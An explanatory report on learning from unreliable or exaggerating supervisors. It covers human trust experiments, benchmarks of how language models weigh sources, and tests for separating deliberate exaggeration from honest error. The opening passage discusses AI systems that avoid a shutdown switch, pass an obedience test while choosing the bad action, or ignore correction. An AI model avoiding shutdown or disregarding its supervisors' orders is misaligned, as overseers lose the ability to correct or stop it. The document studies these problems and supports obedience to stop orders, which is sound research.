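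Even a switch like this fails if the system can avoid the situations where it works. Carey tried two fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes a working system shut down too. Compensating the system for what it would lose by shutting down works only until it finds some small advantage in avoiding the switch. Carey also shows how a system could pass the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. If it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, then choose the bad action every time. The proposed solution is a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the system no incentive to disable it.

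A recent result suggests that more rational supervisors wouldn't solve the problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a system that infers a person's goal from an action that would also have been optimal for another goal. The system can't become certain of the true goal, however rational the person is. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely. The person takes the only action that serves the true goal, but that action and one alternative would serve the other goal equally well. The system can then raise its probability for the true goal to only 67%.

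The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both favour obedience for now. Milli and colleagues' theorem is correct but assumes a correct model, and their own simulations show what happens without one. Carey's examples show that a single error can make a system ignore correction, but Carey invented the 10% chance of that error, so the examples don't show how often this would happen. It is still unclear whether a system can detect flaws in its own model well enough to decide when to disobey. The circular example gives a reason to doubt it, because the learner's evidence that the supervisor was unreliable came entirely from the beliefs that the supervisor was trying to correct.

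It seems sensible to treat a supervisor's estimates differently from their orders to stop. A system can read "95% sure this is pneumonia" as 78% because of the supervisor's record, and still shut down when that supervisor tells it to. Stopping unnecessarily usually wastes some work, while ignoring a justified order can do much more harm.

### How well do people do it?

People face the same problem when they listen to each other or to machines. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI system's stated confidence whether it had correctly identified which colour had the most dots in a brief animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence meant from the feedback they got after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was normal,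 too high, too low or reversed (low confidence meant it was probably right), depending on the group.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a straight line on the log-odds scale, much like the calibration map described earlier:

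logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*)

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and the slope *w* is sensitivity to confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts *b* and *w* to reduce the difference between *v* and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong). Participants began with *b* at about 0.6, so they expected an AI reporting 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9.

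These final values imply that the typical participant began to believe the overconfident AI when it reported about 66% confidence. The best cut-off was 75%, so people had corrected for the overconfidence, but not quite enough. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. They had mostly learned to ignore the AI's confidence instead of inverting it.

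An earlier experiment, in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), had a less encouraging result. Sixty people watched pairs of advisers do a task 120 times, with the right answer shown after each attempt. They then bet on one of the advisers whenever the two disagreed. When the advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, people adjusted for this by almost exactly the right amount. When the advisers were equally accurate but one was overconfident, people should have required that adviser to be about 15 percentage points more confident than the other, but on average they required no difference.

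Differences between the experiments may explain the contrast. Li and Steyvers tested one source at a time and gave feedback on each judgement, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to compare two sources and got no feedback on their bets. People may therefore need immediate feedback on their own decisions to learn a calibration map, and outside the laboratory they often don't get it.

### Are listeners right to punish confident mistakes?

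People are better at punishing overconfidence than at correcting for it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that a mistake damages a witness's overall credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In one of their experiments, described in The Psychologist, two witnesses testified about a car accident, and people at first found the confident one more credible. When both turned out to be wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible.

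Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, found the same reversal when two people gave identical bad advice. They also found that advisers lost more trust when people had followed them for their confidence than for their apparent competence. They argue that speakers who express confidence commit themselves to a claim by staking their reputation on it, and that listeners accept the claim partly because the speaker would lose reputation if it were wrong.

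The Bayesian example explains part of this effect more simply. A mistake at 95% confidence multiplies the odds that the speaker is overconfident by 5, but a mistake at 60% multiplies them by only about 1.2 if the same log-odds map describes the overconfident speaker. A listener should therefore lose more trust in the speaker who was more confident, even if the listener has no interest in punishing anyone.

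How much a mistake should lower trust also depends on why the supervisor made it. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) found that people forgive confident mistakes based on strong evidence, and trust a speaker less for a confident claim that was right by luck. It gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong person because the suspect has an identical twin. Forgiving this mistake is reasonable because even a careful witness would make it, so it is weak evidence about calibration. A learning system that records only whether supervisors were right can't make this distinction, but it could if they also gave their reasons.

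An adviser can lose credibility and still have influence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from someone who was about 95% or about 30% confident. Each adviser was either always right or always wrong while participants were getting feedback. The table shows how credible participants found the advisers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

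| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

The confident adviser who was always wrong got the lowest rating. But how far people moved their estimates towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect.

In a second study, participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Other participants could pay for feedback, but only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, even though the confident advisers most needed checking. A learning system should check a random sample of labels at every confidence level, with a larger sample at the highest levels, where errors do the most damage and reveal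 the most about the supervisor.

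## Do current language models discount unreliable sources?

Language models receive suggested answers from users, claims from search results and advice from other models, and how well they weigh this information varies a lot. One recent model makes nearly optimal decisions about unreliable partners when the prompt explicitly describes how those partners behave. Most of the others in these experiments either estimate their sources' reliability poorly, or estimate it reasonably well but make little use of the estimate.

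### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

The simplest test is to tell a model how accurate a source is and check whether the model updates by the right amount. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw an adviser's answer along with the adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers could hide the model's first answer from it before asking again, which isn't possible with a person.

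When the model's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants if the adviser disagreed, but only 1.1 times as far if the adviser agreed. For example, if the model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. A shift 2.58 times as large would take its confidence down to about 27%. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than chance, usually changed the model's answer if its initial confidence was below 77%. When the model could see its first answer, it switched after 39% of disagreements, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden.

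Those models are now old, but two small models from 2026 did badly on a similar test. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B four-option exam questions along with a "predictor's" answer. They told the models in the prompt that the predictor was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

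Say the model gives option C a 40% chance, and a predictor with *r* = 25% names C. If C is right, the predictor names it 25% of the time. If C is wrong, the predictor names one of the three wrong options 75% of the time, so it names C 25% of the time. The prediction is equally likely either way, so the model should stay at 40%. In general, Bayes' rule adds ln(3*r*/(1−*r*)) to the log odds of the named option, which is zero at *r* = 25% and negative below it.

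| Stated accuracy | Correct change in log odds | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Gemma and Qwen both moved towards the predictor's answer at every accuracy level, including 0%. Without a prediction, each model chose that answer about 49% of the time. When a predictor with 25% accuracy gave it, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. When the predictor was never right, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%.

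The predictor's stated accuracy affected both models much less than it should have. As accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct change in log odds rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Qwen's response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right, but it treated the useless predictor as if it were right 83% of the time. A test that used only reliable sources would therefore have made Qwen look well calibrated.

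The models can move away from an answer when the prompt explicitly rules it out. When a professor in the prompt thought the answer was *not* C, the log odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to work out what a source's low accuracy implies.

Training may partly cause this problem. Guo and colleagues built a tiny model that learned to ignore an uninformative source, then rewarded it for agreeing with hints from any source. It began to follow the uninformative source too. This shows that such rewards can cause the problem, but not that they did so in Qwen or Gemma. The experiments needed hundreds of sampled answers per question, so they covered only models with two to four billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

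### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model may follow an unreliable source because it lacks information about the source's reliability, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) presents *Learn2Discern*, a benchmark that distinguishes between these two failures. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a real news outlet had given a figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times the true value, and asked again. They used 132 outlets for which reliability scores had been published.

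The models hardly distinguished between outlets. When two outlets made the same claim, the models moved further toward it for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The table shows three correlations from this version of the test. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

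| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of an outlet and its published score | 0.41 |
| Size of the model's change and its own rating | 0.46 |
| Size of the model's change and the published score | 0.09 |

The first row shows that the models misjudge outlets to some extent. The second row is probably weaker evidence that they also fail to apply their own judgements than Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest when they point out that 0.46 is far below 1. Even an ideal reasoner would not reach 1, since the right change also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first estimate and how sure the model was of that estimate. Stronger evidence of this failure is that models made little use of reliability until the prompt asked them to think about it.

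Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct first answer when the outlet's claim was wrong. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The oversensitivity to opposing claims that Kumaran and colleagues found therefore seems to have lessened, but the newer models were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Models also used outside claims best on the topics they already knew most about, which is the weakness of belief-based trust described in the previous section.

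A failure to apply a judgement is easier to isolate when the right decision is known exactly. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model working with imperfect partners makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or pay for a backup. Each prompt states how the partners behave and what every action costs, so the researchers could calculate the action with the lowest expected cost.

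In 15 of the scenarios, the best first move costs slightly more up front but reveals something about a partner that saves money later. The last column shows how often each model made that move.

| Model | Average share of decisions that were optimal | Scenarios with all three optimal | Paid to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
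| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

The weaker models did respond to evidence, but often in the wrong way. In 36 further pairs of scenarios, the researchers varied only the partner's history or the rules behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 switched its choice exactly when it should have, but made the best choice in both scenarios in only 86% of the pairs. In one case, it responded to a partner's success by buying a contract with extra protection, even though the basic contract was cheaper on average.

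Several models also tested partners too often. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner wasn't worth the price, Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one example, the test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by an average of 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests across all the models would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

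Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, so the models only had to make the decision. This corrected some mistakes and caused others. GPT-6 Luna fixed four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Better estimates of a supervisor's reliability may therefore help little unless the model can also use them to make good decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a language model can do this, at least when the prompt supplies all the rules, though a real supervisor comes with no such description.

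### Learning from a track record

When a source's accuracy isn't stated, a model has to work out its reliability from past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models learn to do this. The models saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions, then the peers' answers to a new one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. Training rewarded the models only for getting the final answer right.

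The models' accuracy improved, but mostly not because they had learned which peer to trust. The researchers showed this by swapping the peers' roles at test time, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the peers' track records should have done much worse. When the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems and rose slightly on coding problems. The model evidently relied on how plausible the new answers looked. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped below 50% on both tasks.

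Zhou and colleagues fixed this by splitting the task in two. The model first gets only the history, and training rewards it for naming the more reliable peer. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary of the history. When peers gave only their answers, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% in maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% in coding. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of using the history.

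Larger models benefited from the two steps without extra training. In a test with one honest peer and three who inserted plausible errors, GPT-5.2 rose from 92.5% to 97.5% on difficult science questions, and Gemini 3 Pro from 90% to 100%. The test had only 40 questions, so those gains are two and four questions. Relying on a peer's record can also reduce accuracy. When the roles were swapped again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points because it now relied on the wrong peer.

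*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far a source's track record on one topic affects models' trust in it on other topics. It used a story about a village where two people forecast the river level every week. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The model then rated how likely claims were to be true when one forecaster or the other endorsed them. Some claims were about the river, and others gave a natural cause for village events (a summer fever comes from goat pens) or a spiritual one (it comes from spirits of the burial ground).

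The table shows how many percentage points more the model believed a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. For the last column, the prompt cast the model as a villager in a world where spirits exist.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Spiritual causes, if spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
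| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

After seeing the record, someone with no prior opinion of the forecasters would expect one to be right about 86% of the time and the other about 50%. If the river is equally likely to rise or fall, the difference in the first column should then be roughly 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record only about half the weight they should have.

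The other columns have no correct values, but some of the results look odd. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the record as much weight on the cause of a fever as on the river, although skill at forecasting water levels is little evidence of knowledge about disease. They gave it almost no weight on spirits. Guan considered whether this was only because the models found spiritual claims too implausible for any endorsement to matter. That seems to explain Qwen's results, since the gap vanished when spirits existed in the story. It doesn't explain the results for the two Claude models and GPT-5, which still gave the record far more weight on natural causes.

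The forecasters' explanations of their methods also mattered. When the better forecaster attributed their predictions to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the record's influence on natural claims fell by 5 to 18 points, even though the record was identical. Some discount is reasonable, because how someone got their answers is evidence about what else they are likely to know.

### Sources that overstate their certainty

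Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested an extreme case of overstated precision in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. In one version, an analyst who disagreed with everyone else reported 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For a survey of 2,400 customers, the correct interval would be about four percentage points wide.

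When a model saw the analyst's claim alone, with instructions to review the statistics, it identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the group chat, the impossible interval was nearly as persuasive as a valid one. The table covers the study's three scenarios, whose impossible statistics took different forms. A score of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources' average, and 1 means it matched the analyst's number. For the last two columns, the prompt included a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

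| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

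Some models questioned the analyst's interval but still relied on it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", then gave the analyst significant weight. In the customer scenario, models with readable reasoning questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst even then. A simple classifier using the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo could distinguish valid from impossible statistics when the claim appeared alone, but did little better than chance when it appeared among other sources.

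Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion seems too harsh for the first three models in the table. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 relied on impossible statistics about half as much as on valid ones. But developers can write a checklist like this only if they know in advance what the error will be.

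A confidence interval like the analyst's also differs from ordinary overconfidence because a reader can find the error with arithmetic. When a supervisor who is right 75% of the time says "95% sure", a reader needs a record of the supervisor's past answers to detect the overconfidence. Most of the experiments above state the source's reliability or vary who the source is. The two that supply a track record use sources who give answers without probabilities, so a model could learn how often they are right but not how much they overstate their confidence.

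A more direct test would repeat Li and Steyvers's experiment, described earlier, with a model instead of human participants, and check whether the model adjusts an overconfident source's "95%" down towards the observed frequency.

### Do models allow for a speaker's motives?

Some speakers overstate their case because they gain from being believed. *Are large language models sensitive to the motives behind communication?* (2025), as summarised by Chu and Huang, examined this by comparing models with a rational listener. The models took motives into account in controlled tasks, but less consistently with realistic advertising. Drawing attention to the speaker's motives helped.

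Guo and colleagues attributed a hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Qwen and Gemma still moved towards the suggested answer by an average of 0.44 in log odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to 61%. The same hint attributed to the user's dog moved them by more than 2, so the models discounted the malicious source heavily by comparison, but they didn't move away from its answer. In some cases a model treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction.

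Larger models can make subtler versions of this mistake. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 forecast events before the end of 2025 using only information from October of that year.

| What someone said | Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela | Will either government confirm direct contact? | 10% | Trump phoned Nicolás Maduro in November, and both confirmed it |
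| A Nigerian lecturers' union said its next strike would be total, with "no going back" | Will it hold a full national strike? | 72% | The union suspended its action and signed an agreement |
| Lebanon's parliament speaker said a US-led initiative had "collapsed" | Will Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks? | 3% | Civilian envoys joined the talks in December |

In each case the model had found evidence against taking the statement literally. It mentioned Trump's history of sudden reversals, and it had read that the union planned to meet again before deciding when to strike. It gave this evidence too little weight, as it had with the impossible confidence interval.

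Three failures chosen after the fact can't show how often this happens. Politicians often do what they say, and a forecaster who discounted every firm statement would make different mistakes. A fairer test would collect all the questions that depended on such a statement and compare the forecasts with how often the speakers followed through. FutureSearch does report that expert reviewers, across a larger set of questions, found this problem to be one of the model's main weaknesses in strategic reasoning.

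Newer models may have improved, but these questions can't show whether they have if the models already know the outcomes. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, the paper the question set comes from, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had training data up to January 2026 and showed signs of knowing some of the answers.

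## Can deliberate exaggeration be told apart from honest error?

A supervisor who says "95%" and is right 75% of the time may sincerely believe the 95%, which is an honest error, or may be reporting more confidence than they have, which is exaggeration. Comparing the reports with known answers can't distinguish the two, because both produce the same record. A system can sometimes tell them apart by varying the supervisor's incentives or audience and checking whether the reports change.

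Suppose Ruth believes that each of her labels is 95% likely to be right, and says so. Max believes that each of his is 75% likely to be right, but also says "95%". Both are right 75% of the time. Any record of checked labels, such as seven right and three wrong, is equally likely to come from either of them, so no record, however long, changes the odds between honest error and exaggeration. Ruth and Max also have the same calibration map, so the system should read "95%" as 75% from either of them.

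A report depends on both what someone believes and how they turn that belief into a report, so we can't separate the two from the report alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a problem with the same structure in inferring preferences.

Once the system corrects Max's reports, they don't mislead it. Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out that deception can arguably be judged only against what the listener expects, since a speaker can't deceive a listener who doesn't believe him. They add that a lie need not deceive and that deception need not involve a lie. If Max suddenly became honest and said "75%", a system still using his old log-odds map would read it as 60%, so his honest report would mislead it.

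### When the reason matters

The difference between Ruth and Max starts to matter when their circumstances change.

| Change | Ruth (honest error) | Max (exaggeration) |
|---|---|---|
| They see how often they are right | Reports fall towards 75% | No change, because he already knew |
| They no longer gain from being believed | No change | Reports fall to 75% |
| The system starts reading "95%" as 75% | No change | Reports may rise to 99% |
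| They move to a topic where they have no stake | Probably still overconfident | As calibrated as his beliefs are |

The remedies differ too. Calibration training might help Ruth but would be wasted on Max, who needs a reason to say what he thinks.

Max may also know more than he reveals. Perhaps he is 90% sure of half his labels and 60% sure of the rest, and says "95%" about all of them. The system's best estimate is then 75% for every label, which gives an expected log loss of 0.56. If Max reported his actual beliefs, the loss would fall to 0.50. Ruth has no such information to give, because she feels equally sure of all her labels.

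### Signs of exaggeration

Deliberate exaggeration depends on having something to gain, so the most obvious sign is that a supervisor's reports are inflated only where the supervisor has a stake. A second sign is that the supervisor's public and private reports differ. To test for this, developers could choose items at random and truthfully tell the supervisor that nobody who might reward them will see their answers on those items. This test doesn't need known answers, because it compares two sets of reports.

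A supervisor's choices can also contradict their reports. Suppose Max can make a bet that pays $1 if his label is right and costs him $4 if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if he is more than 80% sure. At 95% he would gain 75 cents on average, and at 60% he would lose a dollar. If he says "95%" and refuses the bet, he may not believe his report. However, some people dislike gambling, so developers should also offer him the same bet on items where he has no reason to exaggerate. The bet must also be private, or large compared with what he gains by exaggerating, because he might accept a small loss to make his report look sincere.

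Everyday actions are harder to interpret. A doctor who says "95% benign" and then orders a biopsy is not contradicting herself, because a 5% chance of cancer is a good reason for a biopsy.

Finally, developers can pay supervisors for accuracy and see whether their confidence falls. A supervisor who only stops exaggerating will give the same labels with lower confidence. Payment might also make an honest supervisor think harder, but that should make more of their labels correct and change which ones they are confident about.

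### A gap of thirty points

Suppose Max judges whether products are safe, and one manufacturer pays him a fee whenever the system accepts one of its products. Developers have checked 200 products that he called "95% safe", and 150 of them (75%) were safe. Of the 100 products from other manufacturers, 90 were safe, compared with only 60 of the 100 from the manufacturer that pays him.

The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

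√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.057

The gap of 0.30 is about five times as large, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in a million comparisons. The system should immediately give Max separate calibration maps for the two groups of products, whatever the reason for the difference.

Smaller gaps take much more data to establish. If Max had been right 90 times and 80 times, the gap would be only two standard errors, and reaching five would take 625 checked labels of each kind. A low threshold is also risky when a project has many supervisors. Among 1,000 supervisors whose stakes don't affect them, about 23 will show a gap of at least two standard errors in the suspicious direction by chance.

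### Harder items or wishful thinking?

Ruling out chance doesn't show that Max is exaggerating. People are more overconfident on harder items, and the company's products might be harder to judge. The table shows how difficulty alone could produce his record.

| | Other companies: right / total | Paying company: right / total |
|---|---|---|
| Easy products | 82 / 85 | 10 / 10 |
| Hard products | 8 / 15 | 50 / 90 |
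| All products | 90 / 100 | 60 / 100 |

Here Max does about equally well on products of the same difficulty, and the gap arises because most of the paying company's products are hard. To check this, developers could ask colleagues with no stake to label the same products. If these colleagues say "95%" and are right 90% of the time, difficulty is probably not the explanation. For a more reliable check, developers could pick products at random from a test batch and offer supervisors a bonus when the system accepts them. The products with a bonus would then be no harder on average than the others.

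The company's products might also be less safe, and a report of "95% safe" is less likely to be right when safe products are rarer. If Max's "95% safe" reports are right 90% of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe products, the same habits would make them right only 60% of the time when one in seven products is safe. The system should therefore compare how often he says "95% safe" about safe products with how often he says it about unsafe ones, since those two rates don't depend on the mix.

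Wishful thinking is harder to rule out because, like deliberate exaggeration, it varies with what a person stands to gain. Max may like the company and sincerely believe that its products are safe. We can help separate the two by comparing his reports when he gains from a product being safe with his reports when he gains from others believing it is. If he gets a bonus only when later tests find the product safe, he has a reason to hope it is safe but no reason to persuade anyone. If he gets a bonus whenever the system accepts the product, he has a reason to persuade, whether or not the product is safe. Inflated reports under the first bonus suggest wishful thinking, and inflation only under the second suggests exaggeration.

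The other tests also help to separate the explanations:

| Test on the paying company's products | If they are harder | If Max is a wishful thinker | If Max is exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues with no stake say "95%" | Right less often than usual | Right as often as usual | Right as often as usual |
| Max reports privately, with nothing to gain | Still about 95% | Still about 95% | About 60% |
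| Max can bet on his labels | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Accuracy pays him more than persuasion | Little change | Little change | About 60% |

People may persuade themselves of something because they need to persuade others. A supervisor who did this would inflate their private reports too, and the error would be honest by the definition used here, even though a financial stake caused it. Asking for a private estimate before the supervisor learns about the stake would show what they believed at first.

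No single test is conclusive, but several together can give strong evidence. Suppose the developers initially put the chance that harder products explain the 30-point gap at 50%, wishful thinking at 30% and exaggeration at 20%. The gap is equally likely under all three explanations, so seeing it doesn't change those chances. Max then refuses the bet. If 90% of exaggerators would refuse and 20% of other people would, the chance that he is exaggerating rises to 53%. Next, his private reports fall to about 60%. If that is eight times as likely from an exaggerator as from anyone else, the chance rises to 90%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two tests don't go wrong for the same reason.

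A negative result would be weaker evidence. If Max still says "95%" in private, he may believe it, or he may doubt that the report is private.

Deliberate exaggeration is hard to tell apart from honest error outside an experiment, as the case of stock analysts shows. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites research finding that analysts tend to give inflated recommendations on a stock when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company, meaning it helps the company sell shares. The inflation may be deliberate, since the analysts have a stake, but the same pattern could appear if they had grown fond of their clients, or if companies chose banks whose analysts already admired them.

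### How much can a biased supervisor convey?

A system may be unable to recover what a supervisor thinks, even if it knows that the supervisor wants to be believed more than is warranted. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect either side's payoff. The speaker can reveal everything if both sides want exactly the same thing, but the messages are useless to the listener if their interests are completely opposed, as in a zero-sum game. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the cases in between motivated Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

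In their standard example, the supervisor knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, which here can be the probability that a product is safe. All values of *t* are equally likely in advance. The system's loss is the squared distance between its estimate and *t*. The supervisor's loss is the squared distance between that estimate and *t* + *b*, where *b* is the supervisor's bias. The system is given *b*.

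Suppose *b* is 10 percentage points. If the system took exact reports at face value, a supervisor who thought the probability was 50% would report 60%. The system would correct for this by subtracting 10 points, so the supervisor would report 70% instead, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't keep a stable meaning, though vague ones can.

Suppose a supervisor wants the system's estimate to be 10 points above their own belief, but can say only "low", meaning below 30%, or "high", meaning above 30%. The system's best estimates are the midpoints of those ranges, 15% and 65%. A supervisor who believes 25% wants an estimate of 35%. "Low" misses that by 20 points and "high" by 30, so the supervisor honestly says "low". A supervisor who believes 35% wants 45%, which is closer to 65%, so they honestly say "high". The dividing line has to be at 30% because a supervisor who believes 30% wants 40%,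 which is 25 points from either estimate.

Crawford and Sobel proved that a biased supervisor can reveal only the range that contains the truth. In the standard example, where *b* is the size of the supervisor's bias, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, which limits how many ranges can fit.

| Supervisor's bias | Most ranges possible | Highest range | System's estimate for that range |
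|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 74% to 100% | 87% |
| 5 points | 3 | 47% to 100% | 73% |
| 10 points | 2 | 30% to 100% | 65% |
| 25 points | 1 | 0% to 100% | 50% |

With a bias of one percentage point, the supervisor gives the same report for every probability above 74%, and with a bias of 25 points, the reports carry no information. The widest range of probabilities sharing a report is always at the end the supervisor wants to push the system towards, so the system learns least from the reports that favour the supervisor's aim.

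Several codes can be stable at once. In one of them, the system ignores everything the supervisor says, so the supervisor has no reason to be informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the supervisor sees the item, both sides expect to do best with the code that has the most ranges.

This problem can arise even when a supervisor has no outside interest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, study experts who only want to appear well informed. In the most informative stable outcome, the experts use at most two messages, which can credibly convey which way their evidence points but not how strong it is. Confidence reports are meant to convey that strength, so if supervisors care mainly about looking knowledgeable, a project may learn little more from their percentages than from yes/no answers.

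### Decoding inflated reports

Cheap-talk models, in which lying carries no direct penalty, can't explain why people exaggerate in a particular direction, because the theory would work just as well if "low" and "high" swapped meanings. Kartik's model adds a cost of lying, which might come from audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of dishonesty. This cost is zero for the truth and grows faster than the size of the lie, so reports have a literal meaning that a supervisor can depart from.

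In his main example, the supervisor loses *k*(*r* − *t*)², where *r* is the report and *t* is the belief. Everything else is the same as in the cheap-talk example. Up to a cut-off, each belief leads to a different report, and the system can recover the belief from

*t* = *r* − (*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kr*/*b*))

With a bias of 10 points and *k* = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Report | What the supervisor believes |
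|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 75% |
| 100% | Anything from 76% to 100% |

Max could be this supervisor. When he says "95%", the system correctly infers 75%, so he suffers the downsides of lying without fooling anyone. But telling the truth wouldn't help, because if he said "75%", the system would still adjust for exaggeration and infer 55%.

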